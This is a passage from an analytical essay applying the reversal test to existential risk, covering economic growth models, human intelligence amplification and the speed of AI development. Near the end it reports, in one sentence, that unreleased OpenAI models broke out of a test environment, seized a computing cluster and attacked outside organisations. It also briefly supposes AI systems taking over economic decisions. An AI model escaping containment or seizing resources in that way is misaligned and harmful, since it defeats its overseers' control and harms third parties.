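Yudkowsky's argument is of this second kind, because he expected deep theories and concern about AI to develop partly at their own pace. Another participant, Wei Dai, illustrated it with numbers. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI 2,000, and people now do 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives in about 35. Either way, people have done only 100 of the 2,000 units needed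 for friendly AI by then, so unfriendly AI still comes first, but growth leaves less time for some other event to change the outcome. If such an event has a 1 per cent chance each year, the chance that it comes in time falls from 63 to 30 per cent. To offset this, growth would have to make the event nearly three times as likely each year, and Wei Dai doubted that it would.

Whether faster growth is safer can depend on small differences in how quickly the world gets safer by itself. In the four-stage example, suppose that all the hazards also shrink by 1 per cent a year regardless of growth. Doubling the present speed of growth then raises the chance of survival from 72 to 76 per cent. If the hazards shrink by 2 per cent a year, doubling the speed lowers the chance of survival from 87 to 85 per cent. Nobody can measure this rate for the risk of extinction, so anyone who says that faster growth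 is safer needs an argument that the rate is low, or that growth itself causes most of the improvement.

Whether stagnation lowers risk also depends on how long it lasts. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that further growth may first take us through a period of much higher risk, in which case stagnation might be better. Permanent stagnation would still eventually be fatal if it left a constant risk in place. But a temporary pause can help, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models pauses in AI development, uses a rule that also applies to growth: a pause lowers cumulative risk if the knowledge people gain during it removes more future risk than the world faces while waiting.

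In the four-stage example with hazards that shrink by 1 per cent a year, the cumulative risk ahead at the start is 0.33. Waiting a year at that point removes about 1 per cent of this risk, or 0.33 percentage points, and adds 0.1 points. At the start of the third stage, waiting a year removes 0.17 points and adds 0.37. It is therefore best to wait before the dangerous stage and then hurry through it. Someone can consistently favour delay now and speed later, even though doubling the speed throughout would also be an improvement in this example.

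### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model offers a reason to expect the hazard to fall. A society with technology A could consume A, but a planner lets it consume only a fraction x and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate is

δ = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant, α and β are positive, and β is greater than both α and 1. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and the planner halves x, people consume as much as before, while the hazard changes by a factor of 2 × ¼ and so falls by half. A growing society can therefore become safer without becoming poorer.

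Whether it chooses to depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which a number called γ measures. While people are poor, they want the extra consumption more than the safety, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Later they have more to lose and less use for another increase in consumption, so the planner starts giving some of it up. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls at a yearly rate of

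g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1),

where g is the growth rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a curve in economics on which problems such as pollution grow and then shrink as a country gets richer. "Safety is a luxury", they write. The planner needn't care much about the distant future for this to happen.

The simulation assumes growth of 2 per cent a year, a γ of 1.5, an α of 1, a β of 2 and a current hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years and eventually falls by 0.4 per cent a year, which gives a 65 per cent chance of survival from today onwards. Faster growth helps because the world spends less time at each risky level and because the prospect of a richer future makes the planner more careful now. If technology grew only as the fourth power of time, instead of exponentially, the hazard would fall too slowly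 and a catastrophe would be certain.

The benefit of acceleration is small, though. A sudden leap equal to ten years of progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, while permanently cutting the hazard by a tenth would raise it by nearly 3. On this model, people who want to prevent extinction therefore have reason not to oppose growth, but little reason to make it their main aim.

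If γ is below 1, people keep wanting more consumption and the hazard settles at a constant level, so a catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows. Acceleration can bring the catastrophe closer, because a society that stopped at a low level of technology might last much longer. Someone who wants humanity to last as long as possible may therefore oppose growth, while someone who cares only whether it lasts for ever has no reason to support or oppose it.

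Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that richer societies will choose safety. In 2019, EA Forum users discussed a draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the first version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, argued there that the level of consumption isn't the key, because governments spend money on war and dangerous technology out of fear that a rival will overtake or conquer them, and they can fear this however rich they are. If they solved that problem, he argued, the world could have both high consumption and very low risk. Another commenter agreed, and thought that people were treating a simple model as much stronger evidence than it was.

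Shulman's objection seems right about the planner. When two hostile countries both become twice as rich, each has more to lose in a war, but each can also afford twice as many weapons. The model doesn't show which effect is larger. But his objection doesn't affect the earlier result about speed. If the hazard eventually falls for some other reason, such as a lasting peace that comes with more advanced technology, reaching that stage sooner still lowers total risk. Without the planner, though, there is much less reason to think that the hazard will fall.

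The philosopher David Thorstad made a related criticism of the early version. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that today's dangers are temporary, but objects that the model made consumption the source of risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer version avoids this problem because the hazard now rises with technology itself, but it does so only in part. The condition that β is greater than α still means that people can offset any new danger by giving up the extra consumption that came with it. That might not help much if an invention allowed a single person to kill everyone.

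Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing technology could lower cumulative risk, but only if there were a policy failure "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. They cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that finds present policy far from optimal. But policy that is far from optimal can still improve with wealth. A government that always valued the future at a tenth of its true worth would start reducing the hazard later, and the hazard would stay higher but still fall. The arms race Shulman describes is worse because the policy failure can grow with the economy.

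The planner could also fail by losing control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents the Kuznets curve as a result for an economy that humans still control. If powerful AI systems took over these decisions and their values became fixed before anyone realised that consumption was raising the risk of extinction, they might underestimate the danger and never pay for safety. The hazard could then keep rising however rich the world became. The paper's April 2026 revision concludes that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety, which again supports targeted spending rather than faster or slower growth.

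### Risk from the speed of change

Risk can also come from the change itself. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain state and builds up over the time spent there, while a step risk comes from moving to a new state. Accidental nuclear war is a state risk because the chance of it builds up for as long as the weapons exist, whereas the chance that the first test of a new device destroys the world is a step risk, which people take once.

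Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who call step risk "transition risk", model it by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ and halves the time a given amount of progress takes, so it multiplies cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1).

- If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. An experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster has the same chance this year as next year. The economist Chad Jones assumes this in his "Russian roulette" model of growth.
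- If ζ is below 1, faster progress is safer, for instance because one set of precautions covers many experiments.
- If ζ is above 1, faster progress is more dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to study the results of one experiment before starting the next.

These conditions change if a planner is already making sacrifices for safety. A brief acceleration then lowers cumulative risk whenever ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), a limit that equals 5 with the numbers in the simulation. That limit is generous, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that it depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Testing waste water for new viruses does this, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. They offer the model only to show that policy can change whether acceleration lowers risk.

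If all the risk comes from change, stopping growth entirely is safest, even when ζ is below 1 and slowing growth increases risk. Someone can therefore consistently believe that zero growth would be safer than the present rate and that slightly slower growth would be more dangerous. If there is also any lasting state risk, stopping growth permanently eventually leads to catastrophe.

The newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), combines the two kinds of risk. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

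A toy formula shows how this works. Let g be the growth rate, and suppose that cumulative risk is

X(g) = 0.004/g + 2.5g.

The first term is state risk, which halves when growth doubles because the world spends half as long in each state. The second is the risk from change, which doubles when growth doubles, as it would with ζ = 2.

| Growth (per cent a year) | State risk | Risk from change | Total | Chance of survival (per cent) |
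|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 65 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 78 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 82 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 78 |
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.425 | 65 |

The safest rate is 4 per cent. A world growing at 2 per cent would be safer if it grew a little faster and less safe if a little slower, so the directional claim and its reverse both hold. But any rate above 8 per cent would be more dangerous than the present one. In general, if the present rate is g₀ and the safest rate is g*, faster growth is safer only up to g*²/g₀, a limit that rises the further g₀ is below g*.

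This also answers jmmcd's question about growth that was already two points higher. Someone in a world with 2 per cent growth could welcome faster growth, and someone in a world with 4 per cent growth could reject any change, without either being attached to the status quo. Another commenter, John_Maxwell, similarly suggested in 2013 that the best speed might be a "just right" value between very slow and very fast.

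2PM, a business blog, makes a much stronger claim than the paper it quotes. It argues that slowing down only prolongs exposure to danger and that people can outrun risk. In the toy formula, this is true at 2 per cent growth but false at 6 per cent, where slowing to 4 per cent would be safer. The point that zero growth would eventually be fatal is only another argument from an extreme.

Models from 2026 add learning. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which covers only AI, the hazard depends on how capable AI systems are, how quickly they are improving, and how much people have learned about making them safe. In the baseline case, the capability level and the pace of improvement contribute equally to a cumulative risk of 1.39, or a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. In the toy formula, equal contributions would mean that the speed was already the safest. But here safety research also accumulates,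 and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If risk otherwise varied with speed as in the toy formula, going somewhat slower would therefore be safer.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Developing it is risky because they can't undo it, but they are impatient and would rather not wait. Holding back now leaves them able to stop later if they learn in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous to develop further. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model leaves out this option, because its world goes through every level of technology whatever people discover on the way. If one level were certain to be fatal, moving faster along that fixed path would only bring people to it sooner. If they were able to stop just before that level, slower progress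 could save them by giving them time to learn of the danger.

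## Human intelligence: would less of it make the world safer?

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test for a dispute about raising human intelligence. People still disagree about whether raising it would make extinction more or less likely, but hardly anyone proposes lowering it. Under the test, anyone who thinks smarter people would be more dangerous must either say that mild brain damage for everyone would make the world safer, or explain why the present level is safer than the levels just above and below it.

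### Why cleverer people might be more dangerous

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu published the best-known argument for this in 2008. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend it against another philosopher, John Harris. They worry about "ultimate harm", meaning an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

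1. Harming people is much easier than helping them to the same extent. Most drivers could kill several people today by ploughing into a crowd, but few will get a chance to save as many.
2. Science puts the power to do great harm into more hands, and cleverer people would speed science up. In the middle of the twentieth century only a few states could destroy the world. In this century, perhaps millions of people will be able to.
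3. Among billions of people, a few are bound to want to.
4. Faster progress is therefore worse in one respect until people's motives improve as well.

Suppose, using invented numbers, one person in a million wants to kill everyone, and one in a thousand has the skill to build a virus that could do it. If skill and malice are unrelated, a world of 8 billion people contains 8 who have both. Doubling the share of skilled people raises that to 16. It also doubles the number of skilled people who might stop them, from about 8 million to 16 million. For the risk to stay the same, the extra defenders must roughly halve each attacker's chance of success. Persson and Savulescu's first premise is a reason to doubt they would, because an attacker has to succeed only once.

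Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, called Persson and Savulescu pessimistic "to the point of paranoia". A review, *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reports that he considers cognitive enhancement our best defence against disaster. He also pointed out that stupid or incompetent people can be as dangerous as wicked ones when they control terrible weapons. Persson and Savulescu agreed, which concedes more than they acknowledge. Cleverer people would presumably make fewer blunders, so if most of the risk comes from blunders, raising intelligence could lower the total risk even while giving more people the power to destroy.

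Harris thought Persson and Savulescu wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold, but they deny it. They want research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and they expect cleverer scientists to find these sooner. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, had already made much the same point against their original argument.

Persson and Savulescu therefore have no reason to welcome a fall in intelligence. They suspect that technology has been harmful on balance only since it first made ultimate harm possible, about half a century before they wrote, not since the Stone Age. They also see "almost no chance of turning the clock back on our destructive power". A less intelligent population would still have the weapons and would take longer to find a remedy.

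### The same premise with the opposite conclusion

Bostrom and Ord think that cleverer people could help against pandemics and unknown threats, and that this might even be a strong reason to develop enhancement as soon as possible. But they only list ways intelligence could help, without estimating how much it would help or comparing this with the new dangers they admit it may create.

Tsvi Benson-Tilson, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), gives a more specific argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). His main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He expects AGI to kill everyone unless somebody learns how to make it safe. Like Persson and Savulescu, he starts from the premise that hurting is easier than helping. For example, anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but the cut will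 help only if the person knows where and how to make it. He infers that good results require more ideas than bad ones, so extra intelligence should do more to bring about good results than bad ones. This matters most for problems that allow only one attempt, since nobody can solve those by trial and error.

Persson and Savulescu's own examples partly support him. They write that English settlers spread smallpox by handing out infected blankets, whereas protection against it required sophisticated medical research. If causing harm takes so little intelligence, a lack of intelligence isn't what holds most attackers back. But they can reply that someone intelligent has to invent a weapon before less intelligent people can use it. For example, a terrorist who could never have discovered nuclear fission might still set off a nuclear bomb.

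The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the deadliest tools already exist. Extra intelligence helps defenders most against tools that people have already invented, but it also speeds up the invention of new ones. Someone who thinks the worst inventions are still to come has more reason to fear an increase in intelligence.

### What *Australopithecus* could not foresee

Bostrom and Ord use the story of an *Australopithecus* tribe, which could never have imagined literature or music, to argue that people underestimate the benefits of intelligence. Clarke replies that the tribe would also have failed to foresee the harms, such as the diseases that came with cities. He accepts that a cleverer *Australopithecus* would probably live longer, but sees no good reason to think it would be happier, because people in simpler societies seem to be about as happy as people in modern ones.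 Bostrom and Ord could answer that biases would make the tribe dwell on the losses. Clarke considers this speculative, because people have many biases, which pull in different directions.

The tribe also could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. So even if our ancestors' growing intelligence was good on balance, it may have made extinction more likely. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, estimates the natural risk of extinction at below one in 870,000 a year. If human inventions now carry an extinction risk of even one in 10,000 a year, they are at least 87 times as likely as nature to wipe us out.

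That estimate of natural hazard is for modern humans, though, who live on every continent and can store food. No species of *Australopithecus* survives today, although one may have been our ancestor. A species that can't build weapons can still be wiped out by droughts or cleverer competitors.

### A three-line proof

Benson-Tilson explicitly applies the reversal test to existential risk in what he calls a three-line proof. He asks whether making many people less smart would lower the risk, and answers no. He then says the current level of intelligence is unlikely to be the one that minimizes existential risk. He concludes that raising intelligence would probably lower the risk, but adds that this isn't actually a proof.

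The argument works well against people who accept the first line and are thinking about small changes. But someone who thinks intelligence is dangerous can answer yes to the first question, and the other two lines give them no reason to reconsider. Benson-Tilson doubts that such people are sincere, because they should then be spending their time trying to repair a society that uses intelligence so badly. Perhaps they should, but they could be insincere and still be right about the risk.

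The size of the change is a bigger problem. For a change of one IQ point, the argument requires only that risk rise or fall with intelligence at the present level, not that the relation be monotonic. But Benson-Tilson has changes of 30 to 50 points in mind. If the risk curve is roughly quadratic and the safest average is within 20 points of today's, which wouldn't be much of a coincidence, then raising or lowering everyone's score by 40 points would increase risk. To recommend the larger change, he needs separate evidence that risk wouldn't fall at first and then climb above today's level.

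In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he lists every reason he can think of why amplification might raise the risk. He doesn't believe many of them, though some give him "real pause". One directly answers the reversal test. Society's ways of controlling dangerous technology have adapted to people as they are now, so a fast change could break them. This shows only that fast change is dangerous, though he describes it as an argument that the status quo is best. The present level of intelligence need not be the safest once institutions have time to adapt. With genetic methods they would have decades, because the enhanced children would first have to grow up and few parents would use the technology at first.

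Another reason on the list is that amplification might make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilson compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult but not the self-control. This is close to Persson and Savulescu's worry about motives, and one commenter called it the strongest argument against amplification. Another commenter argued in support of it that almost none of the people with an IQ above 145 are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. He first estimated that there are about 11 million such people, then reduced the figure. He inferred that intelligence does little for "strategic competence", roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. Benson-Tilson replied that a high IQ still helps people who have the other, rarer traits it requires.

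The commenter's evidence is weaker than it looks, because almost nobody of average intelligence works on the problem either. His observation would still be true if one in 10,000 of the cleverest people worked on it and one in a million of everyone else, even though intelligence would then have made people a hundred times as likely to help.

### Weapons that stay when ability falls

People sometimes argue that a species not intelligent enough to build nuclear weapons could never destroy itself with them, so more intelligent people must be more dangerous. Like other arguments from an extreme, this one works only if risk keeps rising with intelligence up to the present level and beyond. One commenter on Benson-Tilson's second post thought that humans are barely past the minimum intelligence for having technology. If so, such a species may not be very different from us, but the argument still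 doesn't show that risk keeps rising past that minimum.

"Less intelligent" can mean less intelligent throughout history or only from now on. A species that had always been less intelligent would have invented less. If our intelligence fell tomorrow, the missiles and the methods for making viruses would still exist, but the people in charge of them would be less able to prevent accidents.

A toy model separates the two. Let human ability A and the level of technology T both equal 1 today, and let the yearly risk be 1 per cent × T/A, so technology adds danger and ability helps people control it. Suppose a species whose ability had always been A would by now have technology at level A².

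| Case | Ability | Technology | Yearly risk (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always a tenth as able | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Always 10 per cent less able | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 10 per cent less able from now on | 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 10 per cent more able from now on | 1.1 | 1 | 0.91 |

In this model, a species that had always been less intelligent would be safer, however small the difference, but a fall in intelligence from now on would raise the risk. Intelligence relates to risk differently in the two cases. Showing that species that had always been more intelligent would face more risk, over the whole range of intelligence, therefore isn't enough to show that lowering intelligence now would reduce risk.

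The model also gives the critic of enhancement a good answer to the reversal test. Cleverer people would eventually invent more, and if technology rose to 1.21 to match their ability, the yearly risk would rise to 1.1 per cent. Duller people would keep the technology they already had, so their risk would stay at 1.11 per cent. In the long run, both changes are therefore more dangerous than the present level. Technology can easily advance but hardly ever retreats, so the risk curve would have a kink at the present whatever level technology had reached.

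This answer assumes that technology would stand still if ability stayed the same, but technology is advancing anyway. Suppose T grows by 0.02A² a year, and the danger ends when T reaches 2 because some invention then makes everyone safe. At today's ability, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance of surviving it is 47 per cent. If people become 10 per cent less able, it lasts 62 years and the chance is 36 per cent. If they become 10 per cent more able, it lasts 41 years and the chance is 57 per cent. Cleverer people are safer in this model because they spend less time at each level of technology and manage each level better.

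In this model, if the danger never ends and technology keeps advancing, a catastrophe is eventually certain whatever people's level of ability. Lower ability raises the yearly risk for the first 56 years and reduces it after that. Humanity's chance of having survived is lower with lower ability until year 111, when it is about 10 per cent in either case.

The critic's answer is therefore strongest when something has stopped the dangerous technology from advancing, as an international ban could for AI. According to Benson-Tilson, Yudkowsky hopes that amplification would help in this same situation, by producing people clever enough to make AI safe while the ban lasts. But some of those people might break the ban. Benson-Tilson's second post distinguishes research that needs huge data centres, which governments can find and regulate, from theoretical research that people can do on ordinary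 computers. Theoretical research depends more on difficult ideas, so cleverer people would speed it up more. They might help less with enforcement, which depends on persuading politicians and the public. I would want to know how well the ban could control theoretical research before saying whether amplification would raise or lower the risk.

### Average ability and exceptional people

"More intelligence" can mean a higher average or a larger number of exceptional people. The usual IQ scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, of 15. If scores follow a bell curve, even a small shift in the average greatly changes the number of people with very high scores. The table gives the number of people per million above three scores.

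| IQ above | Average of 97 | Average of 100 | Average of 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 13,900 | 22,750 | 35,930 |
| 145 | 690 | 1,350 | 2,560 |
| 160 | 13 | 32 | 72 |

A critic can say without contradiction that a lower average would be dangerous and that having fewer geniuses would be safer. Careful technicians and sensible voters may lower existential risk while brilliant inventors raise it. But a treatment that moved everyone's score by the same amount would change both the average and the number of geniuses, so the critic would have to say which effect is larger. If the two effects were about the same size, this critic should prefer a higher average with fewer people at the top.

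A related worry on Benson-Tilson's list is that making AI safe may need extremely clever people, whereas making it more powerful also benefits from people who are only fairly clever. Raising the average IQ from 100 to 103 more than doubles the number of people above 160, but that is only about 40 extra people per million, compared with about 13,000 extra above 130. Whether this helps depends on how one extremely clever person's contribution to safety compares with what hundreds of fairly clever people add to the danger.

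His own goal is more extreme. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* proposes creating many people seven standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in a trillion reaches naturally. With about 8 billion people in the world, there is probably nobody like this now, so we can't ask whether fewer of them would be safer. The reversal test depends on the present value being somewhere in the middle of a range, where it would be surprising to find the optimum. But the present number of such people is probably zero, the lowest possible, and if they would be dangerous, it is no surprise that zero is the safest number. Creating 10,000 of them would raise the world's average IQ by only about a ten-thousandth of a point, so we can infer almost nothing about them from a view about average ability.

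### Who gets the enhancement

Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to an enhancement that only some people can get. They ask critics who object that only the rich could afford it whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage. That question about equality is uncomfortable, but a similar question about risk can be quite easy to answer. Someone could reasonably say that the world would be safer if the people who design biological weapons were less clever and more dangerous if they were cleverer, and that the opposite is true of the people who design vaccines.

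AI researchers are a harder case. Benson-Tilson thinks it might be better if the people leading the development of more powerful AI were cleverer, because they don't want to die and would see the danger more easily. He admits that even very clever people can talk themselves into believing false things. These leaders also have money and status to gain from continuing, so cleverer ones might get to AGI sooner.

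He assumes that, in practice, everyone would have access to the technology, because he considers it unfair and largely infeasible to restrict it to people with good intentions. He also thinks wide access would help, because most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, and a cleverer majority would be better at restraining the minority who try. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that a small enhanced group could escape everyone else's control. It is a weaker answer to Persson and Savulescu, because even a majority that stops nearly every attack could lose everything if a single one succeeds.

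For AI, timing may matter more than any of this. In the comments on his second post, Benson-Tilson guessed that with $200 million to $1 billion, researchers might develop strong genetic amplification within five to ten years. The children would then need about two decades to grow up. A commenter who expected AGI within 5 to 20 years thought it would quite likely come first. If it does, making the next generation cleverer or duller would hardly change the risk from AGI.

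## The speed of AI development: slower, faster or as now

"Slower AI development" can mean a lower average speed, a temporary halt, a lower speed in one company or country, or a later arrival date for some dangerous system. Each has a different opposite, so the reverse question also differs. A company can consistently say that the world would be safer if all companies slowed down, but more dangerous if only that company did.

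### Grace's case for slowing down

In 2022, even people who thought AI might kill everyone seldom proposed slowing it down. Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that they should at least consider it. She had no firm view on whether any particular attempt would help, but thought the first guess should be a strong "probably". She counted three things as slowing down: reducing AI progress in general, moving effort from dangerous work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until people are confident that the work is safe.

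Her main argument is that even an extra year or two is valuable. Safety researchers get more done, hostile governments may become willing to cooperate, and the public may change its mind. A year's delay gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to be useful for the delay to help.

The reverse claim is that anyone who brought dangerous AI forward by a year did a comparable amount of harm. Grace seems to accept this, since the first item on her list of ways to slow AI down is not to push it forward. Many of the people she was arguing with accepted it too. They thought nobody should speed AI up but dismissed slowing it down, so they, rather than Grace, had to explain why they rejected both. They mostly pointed to asymmetries, saying for instance that slowing AI down would anger AI researchers or give the lead to someone more reckless.

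How much harm past acceleration did depends on what makes safety work progress. Suppose an invention in 2012 brought dangerous AI forward from 2041 to 2040. If safety work grows over time regardless of which AI systems exist, the world loses the work it would have done in 2040, when the field is at its largest. If safety work depends on having advanced systems to study, the world loses only a year of studying the weak systems of 2012. Grace mentions the second possibility as a reason to save any delay for later. Someone who accepts that possibility can consistently say that past acceleration did little harm but that acceleration just before the dangerous stage would do a lot.

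She also lists reasons why going faster now might be safer. If companies build whatever is possible straight away, progress may be smoother, making it harder for one company to get far ahead suddenly. Faster progress now may also leave less room for rapid progress later, giving people more time with systems they can learn from but that aren't yet dangerous. She thinks these arguments could go either way, so she isn't claiming that risk always rises with speed.

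Grace treats the speed of one side in a race separately, using a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that AI destroys everything and both players lose 10 units. If the rival doesn't build, the expected payoff is −1 for building and 0 for not building. If the rival builds, it is −6 for building and −10 for not building. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.

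If the chance of destruction is p instead of 50 per cent, building alone gives a payoff of 9 − 20p, and building against a rival who also builds gives −1 − 10p. Below 45 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by building whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built. Above 90 per cent, neither should ever build. These limits depend on made-up payoffs, which treat extinction as no worse than losing to the rival. But the example still shows that whether a claim about one country's best speed is true can depend on what its rival does, even if the technology is equally dangerous either way.

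In another of her models, the best choice is to go as slowly as possible, because half of one side's safety work also protects the other. This holds even though unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival puts all its effort into speed, conditions that seem to favour racing.

Grace guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would be enough to get a decent slowdown. Some of them have since moved closer to her view. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported a letter about controlling the pace of AI, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to do so. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. In Grace's game,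 leaders who put the risk at 10 or 20 per cent would likewise each keep building while wishing that all of them would stop.

### The argument that a pause would backfire

In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. In *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander summarised the debate that followed among people who all thought AI was dangerous. One participant, Nora Belrose, argued that a pause would probably backfire. Alexander describes her side as wanting to stick with the current rate of progress, so applying the reversal test means asking whether a faster rate would have been safer still.

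Belrose's first concern was alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. She thought researchers needed advanced systems to experiment on, and a pause would have left them with nothing better than GPT-4, the leading model at the time.

This claim is about a temporary halt, which adds time at one level of AI. How much useful research people do before AI becomes dangerous depends on how long they spend at each level and how much they learn per year there. Even if people learn slowly during a halt, they end up knowing more, unless research at that level is worthless or misleading. Belrose did think that earlier theoretical work, done before there were capable systems to study, had misled the field. If research on GPT-4 were equally misleading, a halt would do harm and rushing past GPT-4 would be safer, which is the reverse claim. But she also thought that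 researchers' success in making language models behave showed that alignment was going fairly well. In that case, going faster would have reduced the amount of useful research.

Her point about research is therefore a better argument for pausing later than for never pausing. Other participants drew that conclusion and proposed what *Pause For Thought* calls a surgical pause. The leading developers would keep working until they were about to create dangerous AI, then pause for slightly less time than their lead over less careful rivals. If the rivals were two years behind, the pause would last just under two years. Supporters of this plan can accept faster progress early on, but not immediately before the dangerous stage.

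Belrose also predicted that a pause would drive work into illegal labs and countries with weaker safety rules. The reversal test here applies to the amount of AI work in the countries that pause. If each unit of work is three times as dangerous in a lax country as in a careful one, a cut in the careful country raises total risk when more than a third of the lost work moves to the lax one. By the same arithmetic, expanding AI work in the careful country lowers total risk when more than a third of the extra work would otherwise have happened in the lax one.

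Someone who uses this argument against a pause should therefore be open to subsidies for AI work in careful countries, or explain why a pause would drive work away more easily than subsidies would bring it back. One possible explanation is that a ban forces every lab to stop or leave, whereas a subsidy attracts only some of the labs abroad. Expansion in the careful country might also frighten the lax one into speeding up.

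A worldwide pause would leave AI development nowhere to move, but Belrose thought that enforcing one would require some degree of global tyranny. Letting development continue requires no such enforcement. This asymmetry concerns the means of slowing AI down, and gives no reason to think that faster progress would be safer. Alexander considers the worry about tyranny silly, since treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work.

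Some people accepted the reverse claim completely. David Manheim, who supported a pause until governments had set up a regulator, was surprised to find a sizeable group that wanted to return to pre-GPT-4 AI systems for safety reasons. Whether or not it was a good idea, their proposal did not show attachment to the status quo.

There has been no general pause since 2023, so these predictions are untested. Researchers did get the stronger models Belrose wanted, with mixed results. Fist and Khan describe a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. This supports Belrose's view that better models help safety research. But in July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a restricted test environment, take over a company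 computing cluster and attack outside organisations, which makes it harder to argue that alignment has kept up.

There have been smaller delays. According to Fortune (2026), export controls made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model. These restrictions applied to the use of finished models, so they are evidence that governments can delay a release, but not of what would happen if governments stopped development.

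### A halt followed by a rebound

Belrose's remaining objection was that a pause might lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. As *Pause For Thought* explains, AI advances through better methods and better hardware, and a ban on training large models would hardly affect hardware. When the ban ended, companies would quickly build much stronger systems with the hardware that had become available. People would have less opportunity to find problems in weaker systems first.

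A halt with a rebound puts AI behind its normal course for a while, after which it catches up. The exact reverse puts AI ahead for a while, after which the normal course catches up, so it differs from simply faster progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI must advance by six levels and that each year adds a risk, in percentage points, of half the square of the number of levels gained that year. Gaining two levels in a year then adds 2 points, and gaining four adds 8.

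| Course | Levels gained each year | Years needed | Total risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Slower throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Faster throughout | 3, 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Halt, then rebound | 0, 2, 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Burst, then halt | 4, 2, 0 | 3 | 10 |

In this example, a person who rejects both the halt and the burst is right and can explain why. Uneven progress is more dangerous than the same amount of steady progress. But this doesn't show that the present speed is the safest, because going at half speed throughout would halve the risk. Someone who opposes a pause because of the jump afterwards could therefore support a steady slowdown.

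Risk from other causes could change this. If it were 1 point a year, the present course and the slower one would each total 9 points. The rebound could also be avoided if the halt included hardware. The yearly gains would then be 0, 2, 2 and 2, and the risk from AI would be 6 points, the same as on the present course but a year later.

An opponent of pauses could also have a good reason to think that trouble begins just below the present speed. If companies already use nearly all the available hardware, going faster would use little more of it, but any delay would leave some idle and allow a jump in progress later. If a lot of hardware is already idle, however, the same argument implies that faster progress today would prevent a later jump, which is one of the reasons for speed that Grace lists. Opponents of a pause who use this argument therefore have to say how much hardware is idle now.

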